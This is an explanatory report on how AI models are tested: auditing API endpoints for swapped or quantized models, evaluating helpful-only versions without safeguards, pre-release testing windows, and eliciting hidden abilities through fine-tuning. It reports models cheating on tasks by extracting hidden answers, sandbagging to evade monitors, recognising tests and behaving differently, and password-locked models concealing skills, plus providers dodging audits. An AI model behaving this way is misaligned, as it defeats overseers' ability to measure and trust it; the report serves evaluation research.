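The test detected models that Gao and colleagues had watermarked or quantized with a median success rate of 77.4%, using about ten answers per prompt. (Quantizing a model means storing its weights with less precision, which makes it cheaper to run.) In the summer of 2024, they applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's open Llama models, and 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B differed from Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. A difference doesn't always mean worse answers. On a coding benchmark,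 the distance between two endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in their accuracy gaps.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses much simpler prompts, which ask the model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models choose some options more often than others, and the pattern differs between models. Suppose the official endpoint picks the number 7 in 600 of 1,000 answers, and a reseller's endpoint picks it in 20 of 50. A chi-squared test gives a p-value of about 0.005, so if the model were the same, chance would produce a gap that large in only about one in 200 audits. The method combines five such prompts. With 250 requests per audit, it gave the right verdict more than 99.5% of the time for each of the four models for which the paper calculates costs. An audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 US cents, excluding the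 reference answers, which the tester can reuse.

### When the tests fail

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines how a dishonest provider could avoid detection. Its results and those of the other studies show that detection depends heavily on the type of substitution.

| What the endpoint served | Method | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| A model from another family | Equality test (Gao and colleagues) | 100% |
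| Llama-3.1 8B in place of Llama-3 8B | Equality test (Gao and colleagues) | 76% |
| One of three known substitutes | LLMmap (Zhang and colleagues) | 95% |
| One of three known substitutes | Equality test (Zhang and colleagues) | 81% |
| A quantized copy for 20% of answers | Equality test (Cai and colleagues) | About 5% |

The 5% detection rate is no better than chance, because the test also raises a false alarm about 5% of the time when nothing has changed. A provider could therefore send one request in five to a cheaper copy and probably go unnoticed. For smaller models, Cai and colleagues found the equality test close to useless for detecting quantization, even when every answer came from the quantized copy. Gao and colleagues had far better results with similar prompts, so testers should check the detection rate on their own models before relying on a negative result.

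A provider could also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the real model. Comparing benchmark scores wouldn't reveal this, and it often misses simpler substitutions too. For example, a quantized Llama-3 70B scored 77.8% on MMLU, compared with 78.2% for the original. That substitution hardly matters to someone who only wants an MMLU score, but similar scores on one benchmark don't guarantee similar scores on another. One reseller appeared to have substituted Qwen2.5-7B for GPT-4o-mini. Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B scored less than two points below GPT-4o-mini on GPQA Diamond but 11 points below it on competition mathematics.

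False alarms are also common, since a change in the serving software can alter the answers. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to commercial endpoints for two open models with random sampling turned off, and the answers never exactly matched those from their own machines. Miao and colleagues found that a changed setting could make their test reject an endpoint that was serving the right model. A tester who gets a positive result knows that something differs, but not whether it is the model, a hidden prompt or a setting.

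Closed models are harder to check because outsiders have no reference copy. They can compare a reseller's endpoint with the developer's, or the developer's endpoint with its own earlier answers. Neither comparison can show that the developer's endpoint served the right model in the first place.

These tests would also have been unlikely to detect Fable 5's silent safeguard, which acted only on requests about AI development. A prompt about a favourite number would not have triggered it. Gao and colleagues' method works with any prompts, so a tester could have used AI research tasks. But the tester would also have needed answers from the same model without the safeguard for comparison, and no such answers were public because the safeguard was there from launch.

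Stronger evidence requires the provider's help. Log-probabilities are more sensitive than text to small changes in the weights, but many providers don't offer them, and the tester still needs a reference copy of the model. Cai and colleagues consider secure hardware the most robust option. It uses a sealed area of the processor that can certify which program and weights it is running. In their test with 64 simultaneous requests, this reduced tokens processed per second by about 3%. The provider would have to install the hardware and give testers a way to check the certificate, for example by publishing a digital fingerprint of the weights. The fingerprint could show that the weights were the same in June and August without revealing them, but it would not cover classifiers that ran elsewhere.

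### What a tester should record

Without secure hardware, testers have to rely on good records. They need to record the exact test date for a model like Fable 5, because its safeguards were different on June 9 and July 2. They should also save the version string, which is the exact model name in the API, from the request and, if the API returns one, from the response. They should name the provider even when it is an official one. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own platform on July 1, but customers of the Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud services had to wait for Anthropic to re-enable access there.

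The settings should include the system prompt, the sampling temperature (which controls how random the answers are), the token limit, the tools, the version of the harness and the requested reasoning effort. The provider may not deliver the reasoning effort the tester requested, and *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) discusses how to audit this.

For every request, testers should log whether a safeguard blocked it, what reason the API gave, and which model answered. Fable 5's API reports a fallback in the response if Anthropic's servers carry it out, but a harness that saves only the answer's text will lose that information. Testers should also keep the prompts and raw answers, which can serve as the reference sample if someone later suspects that the endpoint has changed.

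## What does a helpful-only model reveal that the public version hides?

A tester at a public endpoint can't tell how well a model would have answered the questions it refused, even with perfect records. The developer can find out by making a helpful-only version, and a few outside testers can use it too.

### How developers make one

OpenAI creates its helpful-only models through post-training, the training that follows pretraining (*Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing*, 2025). For *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025), Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR.AI made helpful-only versions of Meta's open Llama 3 models by training them a little further.

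Llama-3.1 70B refused 85% of the requests in AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions, before its refusals were removed, and 6% afterwards. Its score on a multiple-choice chemistry test stayed at 64%, so in this case, at least, the change did no measurable damage to the model's knowledge.

OpenAI's testers also call a helpful-only model "railfree". SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) defines a railfree model as one with no filters around it and no learned habit of refusing.

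### The case for testing without safeguards

Someone who stole a model's weights would not get its classifiers, system prompt or monitoring, because the developer runs those separately. The refusal training would come with the weights, but the thief could train it away, as Bowen and colleagues did with Llama. The result would be close to a helpful-only model. SecureBio therefore asks developers for versions without filters or safety training, to see what a model could do if someone got around its safeguards. The argument has four premises:

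1. Safeguards sometimes fail.
2. Someone who gets past them has roughly what a helpful-only model offers.
3. A test with the safeguards on can't show how much that is.
4. A test of a helpful-only model can.

If all four are true, a developer has to test without safeguards to know how much harm a failure could do.

Safeguards do fail. Amazon researchers bypassed some of Fable 5's, and a user may not need an attack to get past a model's safeguards. After GPT-5.6 Sol's limited release in June 2026, SecureBio tested the model with high-risk biology prompts. It refused only 66% of them, while the best models refuse more than 90%.

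A helpful-only model is only a rough guide to what an attacker could do. Bypassing safeguards from outside can lower a model's capability, so it is a poor substitute for testing a helpful-only model. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that scores on GPQA Diamond fell from 74% to as low as 32%, though the drop varied. A helpful-only score may therefore overstate what an attacker at the public endpoint can do. It may also understate what someone who stole the model could do, since they could train it further on specialist material.

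Whether safeguards hide much capability depends on the test. Some sets of biology questions trigger almost no refusals, so testers can use the ordinary version. Where refusals are few, a tester can also bound the score without a second model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) does this for a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge that is rarely written down. An earlier model, GPT-5.4, scored 65%, or 83.8% with every refusal and partial answer counted as correct. OpenAI's warning threshold is 80%, so whether GPT-5.4 crosses it depends on how those responses are counted. A helpful-only version could have narrowed that range.

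The premise that a helpful-only model shows the full capability is the weakest of the four, as the paired scores below make clear.

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* notes that even the strongest safeguards offer little practical security if capable open models that rarely refuse are freely available, because an attacker would use one of those instead. This casts doubt on the value of safeguards more than on the need to test models without them. To know whether a closed model would give an attacker anything extra, testers still have to measure it without safeguards and compare it with the open ones.

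### The 2025 proposal to report both scores

Few developers reported results both with and without safeguards when Bowen and colleagues published their paper in March 2025. They credited OpenAI with doing so in its report on its o1 model. Google had reported results only for the safeguarded version of Gemini 1.5, and Anthropic only for a "low-refusal" version of Claude. DeepSeek's report on its V3 model had no safety tests.

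Testing a helpful-only model can show whether it has dangerous capabilities, while testing the public version can show how reliably it refuses harmful requests. Developers may need both results to decide what to do. If a model has dangerous capabilities but refuses reliably, it might be safe to offer through an API, but its developer would need to guard the weights closely. If a model lacks dangerous capabilities but refuses poorly, it might be safe to release now, but the developer would need better safeguards before releasing a more capable model.

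To illustrate this, they tested four models, though they had no pre-mitigation access to any of them. They estimated capability with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions from WMDP, a benchmark of weapons-related knowledge. The questions are mild enough that the public versions almost never refused them. To measure compliance, they had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests that sounded more like real attempts to get dangerous help, and kept the 39 that another model classed as unsafe. An automated grader then judged how often each model complied.

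| Model | Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | Compliance with dangerous requests | Conclusion if 60% accuracy is too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% | API release may be safe; protect the weights |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% | May be safe even with open weights |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% | May be safe even with open weights |

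The best case for reporting both capability and compliance comes from GPT-4o and o1. The two models would have looked alike on a capability score alone, but GPT-4o complied with about 20 of the 39 requests and o1 with only four to six.

The conclusions about open weights are much less certain. They depend on a 60% threshold that Bowen and colleagues chose for illustration, and with a threshold of 80% all four models might have counted as fit for release. A multiple-choice test in one subject is also weak evidence of whether a model could guide someone through months of laboratory work. Bowen and colleagues warned against treating the figures as definitive.

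Bowen and colleagues argue that test results with and without safeguards both help developers plan for failures and for later models. They are replying to some critics who say a developer needs to show only that the model can't do the dangerous thing or that it reliably won't. Their argument is strongest when a developer relies on refusals, because if the model were stolen, the developer would have no safety argument left.

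*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) used a similar substitute for direct testing on open models. It multiplies the share of dangerous questions a model responds to by the model's accuracy on harmless questions in related subjects. Suppose a model with 60% accuracy responds to 10% of dangerous questions with its safeguards and 95% without them. The products are 6% and 57%, a gap of 51 points. A larger model with the same response rates and 90% accuracy would have a gap of 76.5 points. In the Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5 families, the gap widened with model size. The estimate will be too high if models are less accurate on dangerous questions than on the harmless ones.

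Developers' reports remained uneven after the proposal. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked several against STREAM, a reporting standard. OpenAI's report on o3 partly or fully met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one biology test and 8 of 22 for another. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19 for any test.

### The same test with and without safeguards

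The best set of paired scores is in OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5. SecureBio ran its knowledge tests ten times each on the ordinary and helpful-only versions of GPT-5's reasoning model, and the card gives corresponding scores for o3.

| Test | GPT-5 | GPT-5 helpful-only | o3 | o3 helpful-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology (text only) | 46.0% | 40.6% | 44.8% | 40.4% |
| Human pathogens | 53.7% | 42.9% | 58.3% | 46.0% |
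| Molecular biology | 48.0% | 48.2% | 49.2% | 41.1% |
| World-class biology | 47.6% | 46.6% | 44.1% | 47.3% |

The helpful-only version often scored lower than the ordinary version on these tests, even though removing safeguards should raise a score or leave it unchanged. On the human pathogens test, helpful-only GPT-5 scored almost 11 points lower. The standard error of that difference across ten runs is about 1.3 points, so chance variation between runs doesn't explain the gap. Refusals were rare or absent on these tests, so the helpful-only version had little hidden capability to reveal. OpenAI doesn't explain the drop. The extra training may have damaged some of the model's knowledge, or the helpful-only version may have missed some of the training that improved the ordinary version.

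On SecureBio's longer tasks, by contrast, the ordinary GPT-5 refused every prompt. The helpful-only version scored 0.975 out of 1 for designing DNA fragments, 0.825 on a long virology design task, and 0.579 when the fragments also had to get past the screening that DNA suppliers use. It scored only 0.15 for programming a laboratory robot, below the human testers' 0.22. A tester with only the ordinary version would have recorded zero on every task and learned nothing about these abilities.

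GPT-5.6 Sol shows both patterns in a single model. SecureBio tested a launch candidate and a railfree version, both with OpenAI's biology filters off, so they differed only in refusal training. When asked to rebuild published biology software from the scientific papers, the launch candidate recovered 82% of the original tools' performance and the railfree version 85%. On the DNA screening task, the launch candidate refused, while the railfree version set a new record. The railfree version reliably found a known way past one commercial screening program, though SecureBio judged the approach inconvenient in practice.

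A model with its filters switched off may still refuse requests, so it is no substitute for a helpful-only model. In April, SecureBio (2026) tested GPT-5.5 with the filters off but the refusal training still in place. The model refused at most 5% of questions on each knowledge test, but it wholly or partly refused 23% of the DNA screening attempts. On most of the nine protein-design tasks, it refused so often that SecureBio could conclude little from the remaining attempts.

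In some of those refusals, the model declined, suggested a safer alternative, and then did work that partly or fully solved the original task. On one protein-design task, it declined in every run and still earned points. Scoring such answers as zero understates the model's ability, and excluding them discards evidence of it. A refusal rate that includes them can also overstate how much protection refusals give.

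### Missing pairs in cybersecurity

OpenAI said in 2025 that its outside testers in biology and cybersecurity had used models both with and without safeguards. The published cybersecurity results are much less informative than the biology ones. Irregular, called Pattern Labs in the GPT-5 card, found that the model solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. It concluded that GPT-5 was not yet a dependable tool for attackers. But the card gives only one set of scores, so readers can't check whether refusals contributed to any of the failures.

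OpenAI reports that the UK's AI Security Institute has run cybersecurity tests with the classifiers disabled to measure underlying capability. The GPT-5.6 card gives the institute's scores for Sol, including 95% on expert-level challenges and 7 successes in 10 attempts at a simulated attack on a company network. It doesn't give the scores with classifiers on, so readers can't tell how much of this ability a customer could use.

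### Expert probing

Benchmarks cover only the tasks that someone thought to include, so OpenAI has also let experts explore helpful-only models. Seven specialists in biosafety and biosecurity each spent three to five hours with the helpful-only version of ChatGPT Agent, a 2025 model that could browse the web and use a computer. They tested it on potentially dangerous biological tasks, then filled in a survey about how well it did and how much it would help people with different levels of skill.

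OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports an average success rating of about 7.7 out of 10. The model performed about as well as a specialist on questions and troubleshooting but was weaker on tasks that required tools, partly because of technical faults. Experts thought it could save graduate students days of research, but they also found errors that could waste months of a semi-experienced person's work and thousands of dollars.

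OpenAI repeated the exercise for GPT-5, again with a helpful-only model. The experts brought their own scenarios and judged how much the model would help someone like themselves, compared with a novice.

These ratings are useful because experts can spot a plausible plan that would fail in a laboratory. But the experts are still guessing what a novice would achieve, without a control group. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes an Anthropic trial that included a control group. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group had only the internet, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Comparing the two measures what the unguarded model adds to a web search, but the groups were small. A third group with the public version would have shown how much of the benefit the safeguards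 removed.

### Why a helpful-only score isn't a ceiling

A "helpful-only" model may still refuse some requests. One of the Llama models that Bowen and colleagues retrained refused 21% of the dangerous chemistry requests. They also found that models Meta tested "without guardrails" kept refusing some requests, and that Anthropic had not stated how often its "low-refusal" model refused. A report should also give the helpful-only version's refusal rate, so that readers can calculate how much refusals might have lowered its score.

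Weak elicitation can hide ability even when the model refuses nothing. While SecureBio was testing the helpful-only ChatGPT Agent, the product apparently stopped running long chains of searching and reasoning and began to answer after a single step of about 15 seconds. Its results on the selected questions fell below o3's. OpenAI describes its own capability scores as lower bounds because stronger elicitation might reveal more ability.

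OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent card listed training a helpful-only model among the company's elicitation methods. The matching sentence in the GPT-5.6 card, a year later, mentions only prompting and scaffolding (the tools and instructions around a model). OpenAI still makes helpful-only models, since SecureBio had one, but readers can't assume that the company's own GPT-5.6 scores came from that model.

Sometimes another problem affects the result far more than refusals do. METR (2026) had access to both the final and railfree versions of GPT-5.6 Sol, and tried to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of software task (in human working time) that it completes half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.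 Access to a railfree model doesn't settle how to score cheating, and METR considered neither figure a robust measurement.

A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model could do this without being caught when OpenAI pushed it to evade its monitors. Because OpenAI had mostly instructed the model to evade monitoring in such tests, the result is evidence that it can sandbag, not that it tends to. Even so, a low helpful-only score is weaker evidence of safety if the model could have faked it, because training a model not to refuse doesn't ensure that it will try its hardest.

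Finally, the helpful-only version is a different model from the product, as the GPT-5 scores show. Testers with both can partly correct for this by using the higher score on each test. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card similarly reports the strongest result from either version on SecureBio's knowledge tests. It doesn't identify which version produced each score, so readers can't tell whether removing the refusals helped.

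## What does testing before release add?

SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol before release and without safeguards. Testing before release has three benefits of its own: the developer can still change its plans if a test reveals a problem, testers can examine checkpoints that the public never gets, and someone may notice dangers that arise from the company's internal use of the model.

### Changing the release decision

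In April 2026, Anthropic decided against a general release of Claude Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, because its capabilities had increased so much. Only participants in a programme called Project Glasswing received it. Findings from testing before release clearly changed the decision, but Anthropic also ran its own tests and might well have made the same decision without independent testers.

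For later models, outside testers have mostly checked the company's own conclusions. In its system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged the model's effect on its AI research to be in line with current trends and noted that METR's findings were consistent with this. METR (2026) said in its summary for Claude Opus 5.5 that it was not trying to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. A worrying result would have embarrassed the company but not automatically stopped the release.

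### Checkpoints the public never sees

A series of checkpoints can show how a behaviour develops. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes joint work with OpenAI on reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. As this training went on, models could increasingly favour what the grader seemed to reward over what the user had asked for. A tester with only the finished model would see the final behaviour but could not tell when the trend began.

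Results from an early checkpoint can also mislead people about the model that comes out later. Mythos Preview had an "early" version and a much stronger April version, which went to Project Glasswing. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in cybersecurity, compared with two or three months for GPT-5.5. Epoch AI thinks confusion over the versions is part of the reason some people had seen little difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Alexander Barry pointed out in an online comment that both METR's time-horizon estimate and the first results from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) came from the early version.

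### Danger before release

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025, argues that testing just before release suits ordinary products better than powerful AI. Cars and toys mainly endanger the people who use them, so testing them before they go on sale makes sense. A powerful model can endanger the public while the developer is only storing it or using it in-house. Someone could steal the weights, an employee could misuse the model, or the model could pursue goals that nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself off the company's computers. Testing after staff have started using the model comes too late to prevent employee misuse or the pursuit of unintended goals, and it does little to prevent theft.

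This is an argument for testing earlier than just before release. METR wanted developers to test for dangerous capabilities at least before widespread internal use, and to forecast a model's capabilities before training it. It also asked for better security, monitoring of internal use and more openness about unreleased models.

METR conceded in its footnotes that testing before release can prevent a lot of harm by customers, and it did not want developers to stop doing it. It also conceded that openness can conflict with security, since keeping a model secret gives it some protection. Theft fits the argument poorly, because even a very early test doesn't make the weights harder to steal. The company can only learn from it how carefully to guard them.

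The argument also relied mostly on things that could happen, but it is stronger now that developers use their own models so heavily. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Nobody could have learned that by sending prompts to a finished model. But the study is hard for others to check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

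### How long testers have had

The EU's code of practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, according to Charnock and colleagues. METR had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 and used five tasks in that time.

METR (2026) also had ten business days with Claude Mythos 5.1, including access to the model's visible reasoning. It based its conclusions mainly on what Anthropic supplied: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR's own tests supplemented this material. The title "predeployment evaluation" could lead readers to think METR had measured much more itself.

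METR (2026) published its observations of Mythos 5.2 on November 9, nearly seven weeks after making them. It judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, largely because of one strong task result and information from Anthropic. By then, METR had already published an assessment of Anthropic's research, based on far more internal information, and it referred readers to that assessment for the broader picture.

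### What a short window rules out

METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview during a limited window in March 2026. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 16 hours or more, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. That interval runs from about one working day to nearly seven, which is a big difference when judging whether a model can carry out a project alone.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, then fits a logistic curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the task's length. The horizon is where the curve crosses 50%. In a simplified version, a model with horizon h completes a task of length t with probability

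p = h / (h + t)

The table applies this formula to METR's estimate and to both ends of its interval.

| Time horizon | Success on 1-hour tasks | Success on 8-hour tasks | Success on 40-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 hours | 89% | 52% | 18% |
| 16 hours | 94% | 67% | 29% |
| 55 hours | 98% | 87% | 58% |

One-hour tasks hardly distinguish these models, while 40-hour tasks separate them well. METR had too few long tasks and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its suite at the time.

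Extra days with the same tasks would not have helped much. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is more than twelve times the bottom, compared with six and a half times for Mythos Preview. Cotra, who works at METR, blames the wide interval on the shortage of very long tasks and on METR often having to guess how long people would need for them.

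METR (2026) had the same problem with Mythos 5 in June. It chose 38 of its hardest software tasks to find a quick upper bound on the model's capabilities, but the model solved some that every public model METR had tried had failed. METR concluded that it could not set a bound from capability tests alone until it had developed more hard tasks.

Creating new tasks is the hardest part of testing to fit into a short window. If a task takes an expert 40 hours, one human attempt takes a working week, or half of a ten-day window, and someone has to design the task first. Testers therefore have to use tasks they prepared beforehand, which may be too easy for the new model.

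Reruns also take time. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* says METR ran each model about eight times per task. A single run shows only a pass or a fail. If a model succeeds at a task half the time, eight runs give a success rate with a standard error of about 18 percentage points (√(0.5 × 0.5 / 8) ≈ 0.18). Testers can do the eight runs in parallel if the developer allows enough traffic. They lose more time when a task turns out to be broken or the model misread an instruction, because they have to fix the problem and start again.

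Testers may also need to adjust their tools for each model. METR normally uses a standard agent scaffold but modified it slightly for OpenAI's o1 and o1-preview. A tester with no time to do this can't tell whether a low score comes from the model or from tools that don't suit it.

Charnock and colleagues think testers given one to three weeks often find only obvious vulnerabilities. Most problems with hurried testing make a model look weaker than it is, so a model's failure in such a test is poor evidence that it is safe. A surprising success can also mislead if nobody has time to check how the model achieved it.

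Longer testing windows also have drawbacks. The developer has to assign staff to support the testers and may have to delay its launch. If it keeps training the model in the meantime, even a very thorough report could describe an outdated version.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use and adjust its behaviour to match. In an early example from *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025), Claude 3.7 correctly recognised a test and decided not to misbehave. It wrote this in its reasoning, apparently without realising that anyone would read it. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that awareness rose from 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in experimental models. Some models searched for files with names like "grader.py" during tests.

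This makes good behaviour hard to interpret. If a model never deceives anyone in a thousand test scenarios, it may be honest, or it may have behaved well because it recognised that the scenarios were artificial. Testers can't find out which by running more scenarios of the same kind.

This is why Apollo Research asks for reasoning traces and access to a model's internals. A trace can show that the model suspected a test, and testers who can edit the trace can also find out whether the suspicion affected its behaviour. In the o3 experiment, covert actions became more common when researchers removed passages expressing this suspicion, and the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted them. This is good evidence that the suspicion itself changed the model's behaviour.

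Reading a model's reasoning traces is not enough to tell whether it knows it is being tested if it can recognise a test without writing that down. When Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's activations, it found that the model recognised a test without saying so in 6.5% of cases and said so in 0.8%. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* adds that competition may push developers towards designs whose reasoning people can't read at all.

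Apollo Research also wants "steerable endpoints", which would let testers suppress the internal signals associated with being in a test. Anthropic did this with Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview and saw some increase in certain kinds of misaligned behaviour. The method isn't conclusive, because altering a model's activations might affect its behaviour in other ways, and a signal that looks like suspicion may not influence what the model does. Outsiders need access to the model's internals to investigate either possibility.

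A model can also recognise an artificial scenario at a public endpoint, so the case for deeper access is just as strong after release. Testing before release helps with this only if the developer also grants deeper access. Such evaluation awareness is a smaller problem for capability tests, where it matters mainly if the model underperforms on purpose.

### Would a final test have caught the recent incidents?

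In September 2026, Apollo Research claimed that testing only the final checkpoint "could not have caught" recent incidents such as one involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. It said the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development. It added that many risks depend as much on the developer's procedures as on the model, such as whether monitoring covers every place where staff run the model.

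The claim about timing is right, since a test can't prevent something that has already happened. But a final test might reveal the tendency behind an incident if later training hadn't removed it, which would be worth knowing before millions of people got the model. Outsiders with earlier access also might not have caught the incident, because the company's own staff had that access and it happened anyway. Apollo Research has an interest in the answer, as it was preparing to work inside AI companies and has since agreed a four-month pilot at OpenAI.

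GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* similarly concludes that outside testers have mostly examined models through external interfaces before release, while the risks depend on how developers use and govern the models internally. Better tests of the finished model can't show how developers do that.

### The case for waiting

Testing after release has no deadline. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models for METR on the sort of tasks that a short testing window rules out. The new suite included much longer and more open-ended tasks, Newsroom America reports. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful. This finding is more informative about the limits of current models than another score near the top of the old suite would be.

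Release also brings in many more testers. Anyone with an account can repeat a published test, and the developer can't choose whose results appear. Benchmark companies found how refusals affected Fable 5's scores, and LatchBio found which biology tasks Fable 5's successor refused. A single evaluator with ten days could hardly have covered all of that. Other people can also attack the safeguards, and they can keep trying for months. UK AISI had a brief window, in which it made some progress towards a general method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards but did not fully succeed, according to *Claude Fable 5 complete review*, an article by the software vendor CodingFleet.

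Finally, testers get the real product after release, with its final weights, tools and classifiers. Its abilities can keep growing after launch, for example when someone builds a tool that didn't exist during earlier tests. UK AISI therefore recommends further tests when a developer adds web search, a longer context window or a fine-tuning service, or when someone else releases a better agent.

Testing a model after release also has serious drawbacks. Charnock and colleagues point out that safeguards can hide the model's full capability and that rate limits may leave testers with too few answers for reliable statistics. The model may also cause harm before testers have their results.

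That last drawback matters less if the developer can withdraw the model. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 three days after launch and brought it back with a stronger classifier, so a finding made after release can still change the release decision for a closed model. But withdrawal doesn't undo harm that users have already done, and a developer can't recall copies of published weights. The case for testing before release is therefore strongest for open-weight models and for any capability that could do great damage in its first few days of use.

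## Can a public fine-tuning service stand in for a helpful-only model?

A tester has to ask the developer for a helpful-only model. Some developers also sell fine-tuning, which trains a closed model further on a customer's own examples, and a tester with an ordinary account could try to use it to bring out hidden abilities. Fine-tuning does this well in experiments on small models. The public services are much less promising, because they mostly cover older models and block customers from making a model that helps with harmful requests.

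### What the customer can control

OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes the usual steps. The customer uploads a file of requests, each paired with the answer the model should give. The file must contain at least ten pairs, and OpenAI recommends starting with 50. OpenAI trains the model to produce answers more like these, then gives the customer a name for using the new model through the API.

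The developer doesn't have to change all the weights. Microsoft, which sells fine-tuning of OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud, uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on. Much of a language model consists of large grids of numbers, or matrices. LoRA leaves a matrix W as it is and learns two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds:

new matrix = W + B × A

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they contain 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. Google Cloud lets customers choose the size of the add-on, up to 8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A larger add-on can learn more complex tasks but needs more examples.

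Customers can also set the number of passes through the examples and the size of each training step. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices* lists the number of examples per step as another setting. Customers can't see the weights or activations, or write their own loss function, the formula whose value training is meant to minimise. The grey-box level on Charnock and colleagues' scale assumes "unfiltered" fine-tuning, so a public service that filters its customers' data offers less access than even that level.

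Reasoning models complicate this further. Google's supervised tuning doesn't train the model's intermediate reasoning, and Google suggests turning reasoning off or down afterwards. A tester who compares the tuned model without reasoning to the untuned model with it may measure a drop in performance that has nothing to do with hidden ability. Google Cloud also offers reinforcement learning, which does train the reasoning. The customer supplies prompts and up to 16 reward functions that score the model's attempts, so this method suits testers who can recognise a good answer but can't write one.

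### Why training finds abilities that prompting misses

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as having a capability if some reasonable prompt makes it perform well. A reasonable prompt could ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but it couldn't include a French–English dictionary, because the dictionary would supply the ability. Showing that a model lacks a capability by this definition is hard, since the right prompt may be one that nobody has tried. Training can make the model perform well by default, so the tester doesn't have to find that prompt.

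Testing this requires a model with a hidden ability that the researchers know about. Greenblatt and colleagues made "password-locked" models, mostly from open models with about 7 billion parameters. They trained each one to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. Then they tried to recover the hidden ability without the password.

For tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving competition mathematics, a single good example was often enough to recover most of the lost performance, and training on 512 examples was little better than training on four. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer contains so little information. Four examples can't teach a model to program, so the training must have brought out a skill the model already had. Training on examples from one area of mathematics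 also restored performance in the others.

The quality of the examples mattered a lot. Locked models trained on examples from Llama 7B, a weaker model, did better than Llama 7B but worse than they did with the password, however many examples they got. Greenblatt and colleagues thought this weakened the conclusions of an Anthropic evaluation that had trained Claude 3 on answers from an earlier Claude. A tester whose experts know less than the model would have the same problem.

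The researchers also tried training without good examples. In one method, the model answered 640 problems, and they trained it on the 64 best answers, repeating this up to 50 times. This usually worked if the locked model got enough answers right at the start. At a success rate of 5%, a round would produce about 32 correct answers, so about half of the 64 used for training would be correct. At 0.1%, more than half of all rounds would produce no correct answers (0.999⁶⁴⁰ ≈ 0.53). The method did much worse in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a very poor one.

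### Harder locks

Password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that hide an ability for some other reason. Greenblatt and colleagues checked this with tiny models that had learned the lock from the start of their training. Unlocking these models took two to four times as many examples but was still fairly easy. However, nobody had designed any of these locks to withstand training.

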